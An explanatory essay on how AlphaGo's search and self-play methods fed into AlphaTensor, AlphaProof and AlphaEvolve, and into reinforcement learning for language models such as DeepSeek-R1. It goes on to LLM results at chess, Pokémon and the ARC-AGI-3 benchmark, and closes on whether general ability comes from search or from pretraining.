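In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, Hassabis says a problem suited to DeepMind's methods should have an enormous number of possible combinations, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Skeptics said similar properties made games easy for programs. Mathematical problems often meet these conditions, because a computer can check many results exactly.

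AlphaTensor used AlphaZero's method to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices the usual way takes 8 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7, and applying his method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. Fewer multiplications matter because the same method works on large matrices, with blocks of numbers in place of single ones.

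*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. The starting position is a three-dimensional block of numbers that encodes the matrix product. Each move subtracts a simple block, which corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. The player loses a point for each move, so the algorithm with the fewest multiplications gets the best score. A finished game needs no separate check, because the subtracted blocks add up to the original one.

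AlphaTensor kept AlphaZero's tree search, its policy and value estimates, and its habit of learning from its own games. Fawzi and colleagues had to add several things:

- *Sampled moves.* Each position has more than a trillion possible moves, against a few hundred at most in Go, so the search considers only a sample that the network proposes.
- *Practice problems with known answers.* The team added random simple blocks together to make a new problem, and the blocks themselves were its solution. Training on a mixture of these and the real problems worked much better than either alone.
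- *Different views of the problem.* Each game began with a random change of coordinates, which made the practice more varied.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the number of multiplications needed for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76. DeepMind trained a single agent on all matrix sizes up to five, and this improved its results overall. Some skill therefore transferred between problems, though all of them were matrix multiplication.

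AlphaProof applied the same approach to mathematical proofs. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treated Lean as the game. The position is what is already established and what is left to prove, a move is a line of Lean text, and AlphaProof loses one point for every line. Unlike a move in Go, a line can split one goal into several, and AlphaProof must then prove all of them.

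AlphaProof also had no equivalent of Go's empty starting board, from which self-play produces endless new positions. To supply training problems, a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations could be inaccurate without harming training, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from either result.

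Instead of starting from random play, AlphaProof's network first learned to predict the next word in about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, and then to copy about 300,000 steps from human proofs. Hubert and colleagues call the first stage "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller collection of formal proofs. The reinforcement learning that followed used about 80,000 TPU-days.

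The table gives AlphaProof's success rates on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. In the last two rows, AlphaProof also trained during the test. For each hard problem, it generated many variants, such as simpler cases, and practised on them before trying the original again.

| Computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
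|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search for 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times longer raised the share of problems solved by about 11 percentage points, but the trained network already solved a large share with little search. In the two lower rows, practice on variants made AlphaProof stronger, but it needed up to 500 TPU-days of extra training for a single problem, which counts against its generality.

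At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, which is silver-medal level and one point below gold. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, Gemini generated hundreds of possible answers for problems that required one, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

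Some of the transfer happened because the same researchers worked on later projects outside games. Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in Seoul, and David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, both worked on AlphaTensor and AlphaProof.

### Language models with checkable answers

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has much less in common with AlphaZero than its name suggests. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model proposes changes to some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, adds that only correct, high-scoring programs go back into the pool the model draws from, and that the selection also keeps the pool varied. Like AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve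 uses a learned model to propose promising options and an automatic score to test them, but it has no self-play, value network or tree of moves.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists AlphaEvolve's uses as scheduling work in data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication, designing circuits and improving compiled code. In May 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, had beaten Strassen's method at that size only in arithmetic modulo 2. So AlphaEvolve, which is built around a general language model, did better than AlphaTensor on a problem AlphaTensor was designed to solve.

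These methods still needed a score, which people had to supply. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months refining the goals and rewards that steered it towards valid solutions. This is the same kind of hand-shaping that the skeptics' third claim describes.

Reinforcement learning also became part of training language models. In 2022, OpenAI used PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, to train language models to follow instructions, with a model of human preferences supplying the reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that relied on checkable answers instead of a preference model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey later updated to cover this work, DeepSeek took a model already trained on text and gave it problems in areas such as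 mathematics and programming. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the code, and gave a reward if the result was right. The model also received a reward for using the required format. DeepSeek gave this first version, R1-Zero, no human examples of reasoning to copy.

The algorithm, called GRPO, is a relative of PPO that needs no value network. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an advantage

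*A* = (*r* − *average r*) / *standard deviation of r*

where *r* is the attempt's reward. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems have to be hard enough but not too hard. Self-play took care of this in Go by always supplying an equal opponent.

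This method resembles OpenAI Five's more than AlphaZero's, because it relies on trial and error without a tree search. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a failed attempt to add Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaGo's. The team blamed the enormous number of ways a text can continue and the difficulty of training a value model to judge unfinished answers. They still thought such a search could help an already trained model if it were paired with a good value model.

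Rewarding checkable answers was not enough to make a useful assistant. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained the final model, R1, in four stages: training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, training on the model's own best answers together with ordinary text tasks, and more reinforcement learning. The last stage added a learned model of people's preferences to the rule-based rewards, because open-ended requests have no equivalent of winning a game.

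Even in mathematics, checking final answers is a less complete test than a game's score, because it can reward a correct answer that followed from faulty reasoning. Hubert and colleagues make this point when explaining why AlphaProof uses Lean. Language models nevertheless caught up with AlphaProof. In July 2025 DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had reached gold-medal level at that year's IMO, within the contest's time limit and working in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean first.

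### Language models at chess and Pokémon

Unlike the four systems, language models learn mainly from text before people ask them to play games. In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis said that they could not play chess even at amateur level or learn a new game.

General models have done somewhat better at chess. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested an OpenAI model against weakened versions of Stockfish and estimated its rating at about 1,750, roughly that of a good club player, though it sometimes made illegal moves. It had learned chess from game records, and some later models played worse despite being better at almost everything else. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight general models. OpenAI's o3 won, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final by four games to none. Illegal moves decided some of the earlier games. A chess program using a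 small fraction of their computing power would have beaten any of them.

Long video games test other abilities, such as keeping track of a goal for days. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three of the eight "gym leaders" in *Pokémon Red*, a children's adventure game from the 1990s. An earlier Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game begins. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game *Pokémon Blue*. According to Google's technical report, the first run took 813 hours and a second took about 406. A person might need 30.

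Gemini also had help from software, written by an independent engineer, that read information from the game's memory, kept a map of the places visited and let the model call on helpers to plan routes. Skeptics had criticized OpenAI Five for similar help. Because the game is so famous, Gemini's training data probably also included many guides to it. Gemini played far worse than OpenAI Five, but it was a far more general system. OpenAI Five had trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2, while Gemini had no comparable training on Pokémon and could also write software and translate documents.

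### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

A famous game is a poor test of whether a model can learn, because the model may already know the game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tried to remove this problem with *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark it published in March 2026. It consists of small, abstract games that are new to the player and come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by experiment, and scores higher by using fewer actions. This fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, and tests the kind of general intelligence that the argument over the four systems was about.

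Results changed quickly in 2026:

| Player | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People | March | Solved every game |
| Leading AI models | March | Under 1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), standard setup | November | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | November | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), standard setup | November | 79% |

ARC Prize verified GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100%. The November scores appear in two posts the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

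Hassabis's remark that language models could not learn a new game fit the March scores, but the November scores made it out of date. The 2026 models handled many unfamiliar games without retraining for each one. Marcus had expected DeepMind's game programs to be unable to do this.

The two GPT-6.2 Astra scores differ by almost 30 points because they used different setups. The setup is the software that passes the game's screen to the model, stores its notes and returns its actions. So part of the skill still belonged to the engineers, as in the skeptics' third claim. The comparison with Fable 5.2 is fair only on the standard setup, where Fable scored higher.

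A skeptic can also ask how much practice on similar puzzles the developers gave their models during those eight months. The amount matters under Chollet's definition, and the published scores do not show it. Success at small games with clear goals also does not show that a model would do as well at tasks where people disagree about the goal.

### Did the generality come from search or from text?

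For the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match in March 2026, Hassabis listed work he thinks AlphaGo led to, including AlphaProof, Deep Think, AlphaEvolve and a system in which AI agents debate scientific hypotheses. He wrote that combining Gemini's "world models", AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools would be critical for artificial general intelligence.

The items on this list owe very different amounts to AlphaGo. AlphaProof is a direct descendant. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, is a weak example of AlphaGo's influence. It learned mainly from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory, not by trying to beat its own best score, as Quanta Magazine had imagined a protein-folding program might. It supports the view that AlphaGo gave DeepMind the confidence to try hard problems in science, but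 not that self-play or tree search solved the protein-structure problem.

The rival view is that generality came from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and that reinforcement learning made an already general model better at particular kinds of task. The history strongly supports this view. The systems that could attempt almost any task were all pretrained on text, while AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaTensor, which were not, each worked only within their own games or family of problems. Even AlphaProof, the most similar to AlphaGo of DeepMind's later mathematical systems, needed pretraining on text.

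Hassabis accepts much of this. He told Manyika he had no doubt that foundation models, his term for large pretrained systems such as Gemini, would be the backbone of any future general system. He thought it was an open question whether making them larger would be enough, and would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs as important as deep reinforcement learning were needed. The remaining disagreement is whether search and planning are essential or merely useful.

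Whether AlphaGo's search is essential depends partly on what "search" means. A modern language model may try one approach to a problem in its written reasoning, notice that it fails and try another. If this counts as AlphaGo's search, then nearly every strong model uses it and the claim that it is essential is hard to refute. If "search" means a tree of possibilities with a value network to judge them, DeepSeek's failed experiment and AlphaEvolve's success without such a tree are evidence that it isn't essential. Hassabis wrote that the latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, without saying which.

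Three experiments would help to separate the views:

- *Same model, same computing power, different use of it.* Researchers could give one copy of a model a tree search with a value network, and let another copy write longer reasoning or make more independent attempts. If the tree search won on many kinds of task, including some without an automatic check, Hassabis's claim would gain support.
- *Same reinforcement learning, different pretraining.* If models that had read less varied text became equally good at the tasks they practised but much worse at unfamiliar ones, that would point to pretraining as the source of breadth. DeepMind's test of AlphaStar without human games was a comparison of this type, but it measured strength at one game.
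- *Practice on one subject, tests on another.* Researchers could train a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone and test it before and after on ARC-AGI-3. A large gain would show that practice with checkable answers can itself produce general ability. Pretraining would then be only part of the explanation.

Hassabis's own tests for general intelligence would not settle the question. He told Manyika that one could train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026), he said that true creativity would mean inventing a game as deep and beautiful as Go, and that the systems of the time were nowhere near that. Passing either test would be impressive whatever the system's design, but it would not show whether search,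 pretraining or both were responsible.
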